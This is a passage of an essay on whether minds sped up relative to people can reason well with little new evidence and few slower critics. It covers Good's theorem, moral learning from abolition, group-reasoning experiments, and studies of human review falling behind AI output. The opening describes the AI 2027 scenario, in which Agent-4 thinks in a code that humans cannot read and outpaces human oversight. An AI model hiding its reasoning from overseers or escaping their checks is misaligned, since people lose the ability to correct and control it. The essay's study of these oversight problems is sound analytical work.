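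Even at these speeds, the human staff fall behind in the conversation. In April, people need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one. In June, when researchers propose an idea, they immediately receive a report explaining that the AIs tested it three weeks earlier and found it unpromising. By September they "can barely follow along", and they relate to the AIs much as a board of directors relates to its company.

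Speed is only part of the reason. A single copy of Agent-4 running at human speed is already better at AI research than any person, and it thinks in an internal code that neither humans nor Agent-3 can read. The scenario therefore doesn't isolate the effect of speed, and slowing Agent-4 down would not by itself let people follow its thinking.

The Agent-4 collective is less varied than Hanson's thousand clans, since every member is a copy of one model. According to a note to *AI 2027*, it is much more homogeneous than any human organization and has fewer internal factions. According to another, it experiences about a decade of history in two months (a little over eight years at k = 50), enough time for new ideas to spread, mutate and evolve. In this account, the collective's ideas can change a great deal even though it has few internal factions.

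The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule. The measures included benchmark scores, revenue and computing power, so the estimate does not test whether AIs will think 30 or 50 times faster than people. The pace of research is also different from the speed of thought. In the scenario, programmers working 30 times faster only quadruple the rate of algorithmic progress, because of other bottlenecks.

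By November the publishers' outlook had changed sharply. METR, which measures AI capabilities, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. They acknowledged that they wrote the analysis quickly and that it might contain modeling errors, but doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions. All of them now expected that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. The blogger TheZvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

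## What can long thought achieve with little new evidence?

A hermit who lived in a cave from 1990 to 2020 would come out with some beliefs that events had made false. A deliberator that thinks for thirty years at k = 1,000,000 misses less than 16 minutes of events, so its beliefs have hardly had time to go out of date. But some of them were probably wrong from the beginning, and very little happens while it thinks that could expose the mistakes.

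At lower speeds a deliberator can have both problems. At k = 50, 1,000 subjective years take 20 world years, so a deliberator that ignored the news would end up almost as out of date as the hermit.

A thousand years of sped-up thought is very different from a thousand years of history because events have little time to test the deliberator's beliefs. Suppose a society holds a false belief, and each year there is a 5 percent chance that a failed harvest or new instrument will expose it. The belief then has less than a 1 percent chance of lasting a century. If a deliberator thinks for a thousand years in nine world hours, the chance that events expose the same belief is about one in 20,000, so it would have to find the mistake by thinking. The 5 percent is only an illustration, and the true figure may be close to zero for some beliefs, such as the belief that slavery is acceptable, which many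 societies held through thousands of years of events.

### A few bits from the stars

The best-known argument that a fast mind needs very little evidence is a story by Yudkowsky, *That Alien Message* (2008). It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by our standards and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day the stars start changing brightness, one star per second, and each change gives observers one bit of information. After 4,194,304 bits, or about a month and a half, the changes stop for ten years.

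People work out that the bits form a grid with 256 rows of 512 cells. After years of analysis, two theories remain. One holds that the grid is a flat picture of objects in five-dimensional space. The other holds that it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern whose cells change according to fixed local rules. When a second grid arrives, its first 128 bits fit the five-dimensional theory and look nothing like what the leading automaton theories predicted. The third grid forces a major revision, but the fifth, sixth and seventh look almost exactly as expected.

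The grids turn out to be video frames from slow, not very bright aliens who are running the humans' universe on a computer. The humans study the aliens' psychology, talk their way onto the aliens' internet and take over. This takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the aliens, so k is about 60 billion. The ten years between frames are about five milliseconds to the aliens.

In the story, humanity plays the part of a fast AI. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

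The arithmetic partly supports him. One bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability, so it takes about 30 bits to single out one of a billion equally likely hypotheses. A less efficient reasoner, who rules out only a quarter with each bit, needs about 72. A short sentence can hold either amount, so even an occasional newspaper contains more than enough text, but the text helps only if it bears on the question.

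The story also shows thought getting stuck. People across the planet pooled their brainpower on the first grid for ten years but couldn't decide between two theories. The next 128 bits, which took about two minutes to arrive, were enough to decide. People had worked out both theories in advance, just as Riemann invented his geometries before Einstein had a use for them, but they needed an observation to choose between them. A deliberator at k = 1,000,000 could spend centuries preparing hypotheses and then have to wait a very long time for the observation that would decide between them.

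With so few observations, a mind's conclusions depend more on the assumptions it starts with. In *There Is No Pure Empirical Reasoning*, the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that all reasoning from observation needs background attitudes that observation, logic and the analysis of concepts cannot justify. Yudkowsky's physicists begin with centuries of science from their own world, as readers of the story pointed out in comments. They are also much smarter than we are, and there is a whole planet of them. A single sped-up person of ordinary talent has only one of these advantages, the stored science.

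A lone deliberator could borrow one method from the physicists, who show bright students only the first 32 rows of a grid and then test the students' theories on the other 224. They do this because a complicated theory fitted to the whole grid is probably worthless. The deliberator could leave part of its library unread, write down what it expects to find there, and then check. But each book would work as a test only once, and it would test claims about the past better than claims about what people should value.

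Questions of value are also harder to fit into the story because it is much less clear how a wrong answer would be exposed. A wrong theory of the grids eventually fails to predict the next grid, but what would a wrong view about promises to the dying fail to predict? Yudkowsky notes that a bit conveys no information about anything it is not correlated with. The fall of an apple is correlated with the law of gravity. Whether anything in a newspaper is correlated with the right answer to a moral question depends on what makes moral answers right, which philosophers dispute.

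The deliberator takes some relevant evidence with it, because it has a human mind with memories of being betrayed and forgiven. If the question is what it would regret, it may make a lot of progress without news, but its evidence covers only one person's reactions.

In Yudkowsky's story, students who have never seen the full data reproduce both of the leading theories in physics. When he proposed CEV, he expected reflection on values to be less orderly. In the proposal, Fred, who wanted the diamond, also appears as a hunter-gatherer who has to say what the code of a friendly AI should look like. Yudkowsky wrote that Fred would need more than simple facts, because he would have to answer moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. After years of study, versions of Fred separated only by quantum chance would probably write different AIs.

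### What free evidence is worth

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that a consistent reasoner never prefers to ignore free evidence before making a decision. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds earlier versions of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

Suppose a city is considering a new school program that has a 60 percent chance of working. Adopting it is worth 100 points if it works and −100 if it fails. Declining it is worth zero. The expected value of adopting now is 60 − 40 = 20 points.

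The city could instead wait for a free pilot study that gives the right answer 80 percent of the time. In 100 such cases, the average outcome would be as follows.

| | Program works | Program fails | Points per case if the city adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable study | 48 cases | 8 cases | 40 |
| Unfavorable study | 12 cases | 32 cases | −20 |

The city should adopt the program after a favorable study and decline it after an unfavorable one, which gives 40 + 0 = 40 points, twice the value of deciding now. If the study were right only 55 percent of the time, the city should adopt the program whatever the result, so the study would be worth nothing but do no harm.

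Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the general proof, which needs only one inequality. Let g(r, a) be what act a contributes to expected value through the cases in which the evidence has result r. Then

Σ_r max_a g(r, a) ≥ max_a Σ_r g(r, a).

The left side is the value of seeing the result and then picking the best act for it. The right side is the value of picking one act now. The left side can't be smaller than the right side, because someone who has seen the result can still do whatever they would have done without it. In the example, the left side is 40 and the right side is 20.

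The proof depends on several assumptions, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". Two of the assumptions are that getting the evidence uses up nothing of value and that it doesn't change the situation. Skyrms illustrates the second with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. He lights it to check, so he learns that it was dry but can't use it when he needs it.

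The reasoner must also be certain of responding correctly to the evidence. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a "mindworm" in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. If the city had such a mindworm, it would decline the program after a favorable study and adopt it after an unfavorable one, for an expected value of −20, so it would do better to skip the study. Skyrms also imagines someone who draws the right conclusion but then compulsively chooses the worst act.

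*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the theorem from evidence that settles something for certain to uncertain evidence, such as an observation that only makes a claim more probable. The theorem still depends on how a reasoner evaluates acts. Skyrms points out that it fails in evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good the news of having performed them would be. A reasoner who follows that theory may refuse a free look at the evidence to avoid becoming someone who receives bad news.

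Human reasoners mildly violate most of these assumptions. Evidence takes them time and attention. They look for flaws in studies they dislike, which is a weak form of the mindworm. Someone who dismisses every unfavorable study will adopt the program whatever the research finds, and so gains nothing from it. A trial of a social policy also changes the people who take part, a little like Costello's match. So more news would not automatically improve a sped-up person's judgment, although a fairly careful person should usually expect to gain from it.

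The theorem also has a version for pure thought. Good used the term "dynamic probability" for beliefs that change because someone has thought more, without any new observation. Skyrms shows that the result still holds if the thinker already trusts the process. Trust here means roughly that if you learned only that you would end up 90 percent sure of something after thinking, you would be 90 percent sure of it now.

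Isolation matters most under this condition. Suppose the city asks a deliberator about the school program instead of running a pilot study, and always follows its verdict. If the verdict is right with probability p whether or not the program works, the expected value is 100p − 40 points. At 80 percent accuracy the city gets 40 points, the same as from the study. At 50 percent it gets 10, less than the 20 it would get without asking. Asking benefits the city only if the deliberator is right more than 60 percent of the time.

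A city that knew how accurate a deliberator was could ignore a poor one and lose nothing. But people usually measure accuracy by comparing past verdicts with what happened, and a deliberator that finishes in nine hours has almost no past verdicts with known outcomes. It may feel very sure after a thousand years of thought, but its confidence is useful to the city only if it goes with being right, which someone has to check.

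### Which questions can wait for events?

Proving a theorem doesn't require new information about the world, and neither does checking whether a set of principles contradicts itself. The deliberator can make mistakes in either, but it or someone else can recheck the steps. A thousand years of thought in nine hours could be extremely productive for this work, and for questions that can be answered by combining what its library already contains, which nobody has had time to do.

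However, a consistency check can show that two beliefs can't both be true but not which one to give up, and this limitation matters for ethics.

Forecasting depends much more on events. A weather forecaster who works for ten years can compare about 3,650 daily forecasts with the weather. In ten subjective years, a deliberator could compare three or four at k = 1,000 and almost certainly none at k = 1,000,000. It could practice on old weather records, but they wouldn't show that the climate had changed or that its method worked only on past weather.

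Designing social institutions also requires learning from events, because institutions depend on how people respond to them. Someone planning to replace slavery with wage labor would want to know how many freed people would stay on the plantations and what terms they would accept as fair. The planner can reason about possible answers, but the people concerned will often do something the planner didn't consider.

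People disagree about whether moral questions can be settled by thought alone, as proofs can, or need evidence from experience, as questions about institutions do. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people should be free to carry out "experiments in living", because the worth of a way of life becomes clear in practice. At twenty, Mill had asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he was working for succeeded, realized that he would not, and fallen into a long depression. Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, treats his upbringing and its failure as an experiment that counted against the theory of happiness his father taught him.

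A sped-up deliberator with a virtual home could experiment with its own life at any speed, by changing how it lived and seeing how it felt after ten subjective years. It could not test a new labor law that way, because ordinary people would have to live under the law at their own pace.

### Anderson on the abolition of slavery

Anderson applies Mill's idea to the abolition of slavery. University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* recounts her 2014 lecture on the British case, which opens with John Newton, who wrote "Amazing Grace". Newton was a deeply religious man who captained slave ships and tortured and killed captives without moral scruples. He looked back on this with horror only after the abolitionist movement had seriously begun to challenge the trade. Anderson argues that powerful people confuse their own interests with what is right until others challenge them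 on it, and that social movements succeed when they build institutions in which new norms work.

Anderson explains why argument alone did so little against slavery. White abolitionists appealed to principles such as the Golden Rule and the equality of humans before God, but defenders of slavery could accept these principles and dispute how they applied. Reflective equilibrium didn't clearly favor the abolitionists either, because many of them shared racist and authoritarian premises with their opponents. If Anderson is right, a solitary deliberator with those premises could spend centuries making its beliefs fit together and still defend slavery.

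Anderson (2013), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, asks how we could know that abolition was a case of moral learning without simply relying on what we now believe. She proposes judging the change by how it came about. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, names two processes that give us reason to trust a new norm: reducing bias and experimenting with ways of living. Skyrms's version of Good's theorem has a similar condition, since there too trust in a result depends on trust in the process behind it.

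One reply is that argument alone could have shown that slavery was wrong, as it apparently did for a few people. According to the Open University, Jean Bodin called for abolition in the 1570s and Antonio Vieira in the 1650s, long before the British movement of the 1780s, although most moral and political philosophy took slavery for granted. On this view, the movement gave political power and publicity to a truth that a careful thinker could already have found.

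*Making Sense of Moral Change*, by the historian Christopher Brown, gives this reply some support by tracing the start of the British campaign to circumstances created by the American Revolution and its aftermath. Those circumstances explain why people organized when they did, but they don't show that people had lacked a good argument before. However, Brown stressed in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast how rare the outcome was. People in many civilizations questioned slavery, but no lasting or successful moral campaign against it appeared before the British one. So a thinker could have reached the right answer by argument, but most didn't. This matters because a deliberator's sponsor needs to know what the deliberator is likely to conclude.

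Anderson (2014) has a stronger case on what should replace slavery. *The Quest for Free Labor* examines the labor systems that Haiti, Jamaica and the United States tried after emancipation. She argues that in all three, freed people contested the terms of their work and gained more freedom than many white abolitionists had argued for. Their resistance also changed how others understood freedom and partly corrected racist beliefs about them.

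A skeptic could answer that the freed people won better terms by bargaining hard, not by discovering a moral truth. Anderson's comparison also depends on a guess about where a thousand years of debate on free labor, begun in 1780, would have led without them. Still, a fair labor system must account for what the workers want and will accept, and the abolitionists could not learn that by arguing among themselves. According to Examining Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), her view is that answering the question took many years and many kinds of people, and that some of the inquiry consisted of action.

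A solitary deliberator that started with good enough premises could plausibly conclude that slavery is wrong. It would have much more trouble working out the terms on which formerly enslaved people should live and work, because most of the relevant evidence would come from them.

### A simulated world where astrology works

A designer might try to supply the missing experience by giving the deliberator a simulated world to live in. Alex Flint, who writes about AI alignment, illustrates what could go wrong by imagining a history in which people develop machine learning while still believing that the positions of the planets determine human fates. Their researchers want to implement CEV, so they build a model of a person, let it live for a long time in a simulated environment, and then ask it what an AI should do.

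The researchers also use machine learning to build the simulated environment. Their first versions don't show the astrological effects that everyone believes are real, so the researchers adjust the models until the effects appear. The simulated person then lives in a world where astrology works and comes to believe in it. Flint asks whether that person is truly wise.

The person may have reasoned perfectly. Suppose they start with odds of 1,000 to 1 against astrology, and each horoscope that comes true doubles the odds in its favor. After twenty such horoscopes, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favor. Good's theorem doesn't prevent this error, because it shows only that evidence is valuable as judged by the reasoner's own beliefs. The simulated observations reflect the designers' beliefs, but the person treats them as information about the planets.

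A fast em with a slow network connection is better off in this respect. It gets very little news, but that news comes from the real world. Its library contains its writers' errors, but also their disagreements and the measurements they couldn't explain. Flint's researchers removed this kind of anomaly when they adjusted their models.

Designers could avoid the astrology mistake by fitting their models to measurements and not changing the models when the results were surprising. Flint thinks this would not be enough, because every modeling method has some assumptions that its users don't notice. His example is our belief that the universe has a state that changes over time according to laws. His worry is hard to assess, since nobody can list the assumptions they haven't noticed.

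The danger is easier to see in simulations of society. Physicists have well-tested equations for how planets move, but nobody has equally good equations for how people respond to a new institution, so designers would have to rely much more on their existing beliefs about people. A Jamaican planter in 1830 who was certain that freed people would refuse to work for wages could have built a simulated Jamaica in which they did refuse, and a deliberator inside it would have seen emancipation fail.

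## What do slower colleagues contribute that solitary thought does not?

A planter who built such a simulation might never find the mistake in it, but a visitor who expected freed people to work for wages would probably look for one. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), argue that human reasoning normally works like this. According to their argumentative theory, people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade each other and to judge each other's arguments.

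The theory starts from the fact that people depend on what others tell them, even though others may be mistaken or lying. Listeners need a way to avoid being fooled often without rejecting so much that they learn very little. Arguments provide one, because even a speaker whom nobody trusts can show that a claim follows from things the listener already accepts. If reasoning evolved for this purpose, we would expect people to be lax with their own arguments, which they make to support a claim, and strict with other people's, which they check for mistakes.

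In one experiment, the experimenter has a secret rule for sequences of three numbers and reveals only that 2, 4, 6 obeys it. Participants guess the rule and test their guess by proposing sequences of their own. They nearly always propose sequences that fit the guess, and even when the experimenter asks them to try to refute it, fewer than one in ten succeed. People seem more willing to attack a guess, and quicker to abandon it, when they think somebody else made it.

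More time to think alone doesn't reliably help. Mercier and Sperber describe a 1973 study in which people heard a recording of someone very pleasant or very unpleasant. Those who then had time to think about the person formed more extreme opinions than those given a distracting task. A later study found that opinions became more extreme the longer people thought. In politics, well-informed people are the most likely to hold their original view more strongly after encountering an opposing argument, because they know enough to find its flaws.

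A sped-up deliberator would have an enormous library and more time to think than anyone in history. The experiments give reason to doubt that people will correct their errors if they think for long enough. They don't show that a thousand years of thought would produce a fanatic, because they were done in a laboratory and the effect may level off.

Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepted much of this evidence but not the whole conclusion. He replied that even if reasoning began as a tool for argument, people later used it to reflect and to weigh the consequences of decisions. That seems right, since people sometimes reason well alone. Psychologists have measured how much better people do when they have someone to argue with, and this matters more for a deliberator than the origin of reasoning.

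### Groups that solve what their members cannot

A standard test is psychologist Peter Wason's selection task. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to check the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Many choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

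In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil compared people who worked on this task alone with people who discussed it in small groups, some of whom had first tried it by themselves. About 10 to 20 percent solved it alone, and 70 to 80 percent solved it in groups.

Part of the gain comes from having more people. If 15 percent of people can solve the task alone, a random group of five has a 56 percent chance of including at least one of them. The groups did better than that, so some probably worked out the answer together. The solver also has to convince the others, and in transcripts of such discussions, most people give up their first answer only after thorough persuasion.

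Groups might still follow whoever sounds most certain. Trouche, Sander and Mercier tested this in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), giving students in Switzerland the following problem. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that it is impossible to tell.

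The students answered alone, rated their confidence, and then discussed the problem in groups of three to five until they agreed. In 11 of the 22 groups analyzed, at least one member had the right answer beforehand, and all 11 groups adopted it. In four of those 11, the most confident member had been wrong. Three more groups found the answer although no member had started with it. One other group rejected a correct member's answer, but the researchers excluded it because it had reasonably argued that a widow might count as neither married nor unmarried.

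Trouche and colleagues also gave three arithmetic problems to French ten-year-olds. The table shows their results together with those for adults.

| Problem | Correct alone | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Selection task, adults | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Paul, Linda and Patrick, adults | 22% | 63% |
| First arithmetic problem, children | 7% | 31% |
| Second arithmetic problem, children | 13% | 61% |
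| Third arithmetic problem, children | 25% | 56% |

Good arguments usually beat confidence on these problems, but less reliably on the third, about a stamp collector who buys and sells. The right answer prevailed in only eight of the 13 groups where somebody had it, and groups often adopted a confident child's answer even when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that some children understood the problem but found it hard to contradict a classmate who sounded sure.

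### A letter or a conversation?

A deliberator that can't hold a conversation can still read letters, so it matters how much of a conversation's benefit a letter provides. Two experiments by Trouche and colleagues are relevant here. In the first, 42 students in Paris solved short trick problems. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the student must find the price of the ball. The answer is five cents, although ten comes to mind first. Each student then read a short argument by an earlier participant, with no sign of how sure its author had been. In 40 cases, a student with a wrong answer read a good argument, and 18 times the student switched to the right answer. In 35 cases, a student with the right answer read a bad argument, and nobody switched.

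In a larger online experiment with the problem about Paul and Linda, 39 percent of those who gave the usual wrong answer changed it after reading one argument. People who were very sure of their answer were no less likely to change it than the others. This gives some reason to hope that a deliberator that has become certain of something false can still be corrected.

A written argument therefore corrected somewhat under half of the mistakes, while a discussion with someone who knew the answer corrected nearly all of them. The comparison is rough because the participants were different, but the researchers offer a plausible reason for the gap. People in a discussion can rephrase an argument and answer objections, and a fast mind loses this kind of exchange first.

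Sponsors could put thousands of written arguments into the deliberator's library before it starts, but nobody can write in advance the objection to a mistake it will make in its three-hundredth year. The experimenters could choose arguments against the mistake most people would make because they knew what it was. The deliberator may not look for objections either. In the online experiment, the most common confidence rating among people with the usual wrong answer was the highest on the scale, and someone that certain has little reason to recheck, even with a thousand years to do it.

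### Do moral questions work the same way?

Someone who understands the answer to any of these problems can demonstrate it to the others. Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that results are "very mixed" on the many other kinds of task that groups have tried. Groups estimating quantities, for instance, give more weight to their more confident members. On questions of perception or general knowledge, researchers can reproduce a group's answer fairly well by weighting each member's opinion by confidence, as if the discussion had added little.

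Discussion can also fail when nobody present has the necessary concept. Trouche and colleagues mention a physics problem that depended on the difference between ordinary and angular speed, which 13-year-olds had probably never come across. Groups did worse on it than individuals, possibly because the more sensible arguments supported the wrong answer. The same could easily happen in moral disputes. If everyone in an eighteenth-century debate lacked the idea that a servant might refuse an order, more debate might only have strengthened the case for obedience.

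*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) reports a randomized experiment on something simpler than discussion. In it, 2,159 people each judged two moral dilemmas. Before judging them again, some saw a brief summary of how controversial the dilemma was, some saw how certain the people on each side were, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Judgments weakened in 5.3 percent of cases in the control group, compared with 15.9 percent among people who saw the controversy, 10.6 percent among those who saw the certainty and 12.1 percent among those who saw both. All three summaries also made more people keep their verdict and become surer of it.

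Learning what others think changes some moral judgments, in both directions, but most judgments did not weaken in any group. The experiment cannot show whether people moved toward better answers, because moral dilemmas have no agreed answers to check against. It also doesn't measure what a deliberator would lose through isolation, because summaries of other people's opinions need no reply, and the deliberator could read thousands of them at any speed.

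The results of the group experiments probably do apply to the parts of a moral question that someone can demonstrate. Suppose the deliberator believes that all suffering matters equally, and also that nobody needs to consider what happens to farm animals. A colleague can point out that these beliefs are consistent only if farm animals don't suffer, and then bring evidence about whether they do. If the argumentative theory is right, the deliberator will be slower than a critic to notice such problems in its own views.

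Critics also contribute premises that the deliberator would not have thought of. Mercier and Sperber point out that people are often best placed to find arguments for their own side, and this was true of the freed people who contested the terms of their labor. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas went further and held that no one can count a norm as justified until the people it affects have actually discussed it. The psychological evidence supports only the weaker claim that people who disagree catch each other's mistakes.

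Slower colleagues have to disagree with the deliberator to test its reasoning. When like-minded people discuss their shared opinion, each hears new reasons for it and nobody tests them, so the opinion usually gets stronger. This is a problem for a deliberator whose only fast companions are copies likely to share its errors.

### Seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem

The mathematician Andrew Wiles is the obvious example of what a person can achieve alone. In 1986 he began trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians had failed to prove it for about 350 years. Wiles worked at home in Princeton for about seven years and told almost nobody except his wife until near the end. He later explained that too many spectators would have destroyed the undivided concentration he needed. In June 1993 he announced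 a proof.

That August a colleague, Nick Katz, who was refereeing part of the manuscript, asked about a step that Wiles found he could not justify. Katz had attended a lecture course on part of the argument earlier that year, and neither man had noticed the gap then. Wiles tried to repair it alone, then brought in his former student Richard Taylor, and in September 1994 found a way around it. The complete proof appeared in 1995.

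Wiles's case is good evidence that long private work can produce ideas that constant conversation might have prevented, but much weaker evidence that someone working alone can tell when the work is correct. Wiles was among the best in the world at his subject and had every reason to check his argument, yet he missed the gap until a referee's question exposed it. He also had a clear standard for success, which someone deciding what people should value lacks.

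In 1991, five years into his solitary work on Fermat's Last Theorem, Wiles heard about a new method that other mathematicians had just developed, and it became central to his attempt. A deliberator at k = 1,000 would do his seven years of work in about two and a half days, and there is almost no chance that a useful new method would appear in that time. If it then submitted its proof for review, the two months between Wiles's announcement and Katz's question would be about 165 years of its own time. It could spend those years building further results on the step that failed, unless it stopped work.

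### Can slower people still check the answer?

Katz could find the gap because he already knew much of the mathematics that the proof used. The people who receive a deliberator's conclusion may not have that background. Yudkowsky used "distance" to describe how hard a conclusion is to explain to such people, and he distinguished three grades of it.

At short distance, the person would readily agree once somebody explained the wish. Fred, for example, only has to hear which box the diamond is in. At medium distance, the person would need extended education and argument, after which the conclusion would seem obvious. Yudkowsky classed Fred's rejection of his own plan to kill Steve as medium distance. At long distance, the present person would find the conclusion "blankly incomprehensible" rather than annoying or outrageous.

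Yudkowsky illustrates a long-distance wish by supposing an 80 percent probability that our far-future selves would attach a huge value to cheesecake, for no reason we can understand. He thought this might not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably was a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. This precaution is sensible, but it depends on somebody noticing that the conclusion is at long distance. A conclusion that we misunderstand could look like one we understand and agree with.

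The distance between a deliberator's conclusions and what other people can understand depends on the amount of thinking, not its speed. Someone who reflected for a century at ordinary speed might end up just as hard to understand, but colleagues would have had time to read each step and object before the next one relied on it. At k = 1,000, the same century of thought takes 37 days. If other people needed a year of study for every fifty years of the deliberator's thought, they would need two years to catch up. The ratio is invented, but people would have to be taught any medium-distance conclusion, and they learn at ordinary speed.

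*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured what happened to checking after a much smaller increase in output. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company asked its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The researchers counted the pull requests of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the company accepts them.

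| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The researchers' main estimate is that using AI raised a developer's output by 46 percent, which explains only part of the doubling in output. More people were also contributing, so the total number of pull requests roughly tripled. The number of reviewers grew only by half, leaving each with about twice as many pull requests to handle. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved about twice as many without comment than before. Together, the table and the growth in volume imply that roughly four times as many pull requests went through without comment from a human reviewer.

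Human review was therefore the scarce resource, but the company didn't make the code wait for it. It automated much of the reviewing and accepted less human review. Reversals of accepted changes did not become more common, and neither did follow-up repairs, as far as the data could show. This may mean that many of the reviews people no longer did had been of little use, although He and colleagues caution that their measures miss some defects and reveal little about how hard the code will be to maintain.

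Code review is only a partial analogy for checking a deliberator. Software developers can run a program and see whether it crashes, so they can still find mistakes that a careless review missed. A sponsor who acts on bad moral advice may get no such warning. Reviewers also know the system they are reviewing, while the deliberator's readers may lack the concepts it has developed. On the other hand, a sponsor may need to check only one conclusion and the argument for it, which is far less reading than thousands of pull requests. The study is most useful as evidence of what institutions do under pressure. The company reduced human checking instead of slowing down after output only doubled, a small change compared with a mind thinking a thousand times faster.

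Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found a similar trend in leading open-source AI projects, where the amount of code rose and human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. They argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before any of it becomes too hard for experts to understand. In Yudkowsky's terms, people can lose track of short-distance conclusions because there are too many of them.

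The proposed remedy is an audit of people's understanding. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, and the team responsible for it must explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. No one has to understand everything, but each key aspect must be understood by someone on the team. If the team fails, development of that piece stops until they can explain it.

A sponsor could refuse to act on the deliberator's advice until a few ordinary people could explain and defend it without the deliberator present. Conclusions far from what people already understand would fail this test, and moderately distant ones would have to wait while people studied, which would use up much of the time that speed had saved. Passing would show only that people understood the advice, not that it was right, since well-read defenders of slavery could also have explained their position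 at length.

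## What happens to people who live and work cut off from others?

Nobody has run a sped-up mind, so the nearest human evidence comes from astronauts and from volunteers who spend months in mock spacecraft while researchers delay their messages. These people wait for replies, see few outside events and talk mostly within a closed group, as a sped-up deliberator would, but they also live in cramped quarters, sometimes in danger, and think at ordinary speed. A deliberator could have a spacious virtual home, so any harm from confinement might not affect it.

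To a mind at k = 50, a colleague who takes one minute to answer seems to take 50 minutes. An astronaut on Mars could wait about as long for an answer from Earth, with up to 44 minutes for the radio signal's round trip and six for someone to write a short reply. The table converts the delays in the main studies in the same way. The last two columns show how quickly an ordinary person would have to answer a deliberator for it to wait no longer than the crew waited for the signals alone.

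| Study | People cut off | Length | Longest round trip for a signal | Matching reply time at k = 50 | Matching reply time at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space station | 3 | 4 delayed tasks | 100 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| SIRIUS-19 | 6 | 120 days | 10 minutes | 12 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| Mars-500 | 6 | 520 days | 40 minutes | 48 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| CHAPEA | 4 per mission | 378 days | 44 minutes | 53 seconds | 2.6 seconds |

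A friend might manage a one-line answer in 53 seconds, but nobody can answer a serious question in 2.6 seconds. The crews in these studies are therefore comparable to a deliberator only up to k = 50, and a kilo-em would be far more cut off than any of them.

### Delays of a few minutes

*Communication Delays Impact Behavior and Performance Aboard the International Space Station* (Kintz and Palinkas, 2016) describes an experiment in which three astronauts and 18 ground staff carried out ten tasks together, including cleaning, repairs and loading cargo. On four of them, every voice, text or video message took 50 seconds to arrive. NASA's mission managers suggested that delay because they thought it would not endanger the station.

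After each task, the participants rated how well they had performed and understood each other, and the astronauts also rated how the crew had got along. According to *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research* (Karasinski, Landon and colleagues, 2025), the crew's well-being and the quality of communication were significantly lower on the delayed tasks, and people reported stress and frustration. Lawrence Palinkas, who led the study, told I-Connect007 that the frustration came when crew members needed to communicate quickly.

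The astronauts' results come from only 22 questionnaires, filled in by three people. Palinkas, Chou and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impact of Communication Delay on Behavioral Health and Performance*, had planned 16 tasks, half of them with a delay. The astronauts said afterward that some tasks had involved too little talk with the ground to be a good test. The researchers also left out standard questionnaires on stress and social support because NASA's Astronaut Office had concerns about them. The experiment suggests that a wait of under two minutes can irritate people doing a job together, but it didn't test how well they reasoned.

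With longer delays, people seem to stop expecting help. Palinkas and colleagues also report on a crew in the undersea laboratory Aquarius, who worked on three urgent and unfamiliar tasks with no communication delay, a five-minute one-way delay and a ten-minute one. The crew felt that a five-minute delay was as bad as no communication. One participant said, "Whether it was 5 minutes or 20 minutes, we were on our own". In a practice emergency involving a lionfish sting, the wait for a doctor's advice put the patient's safety at risk.

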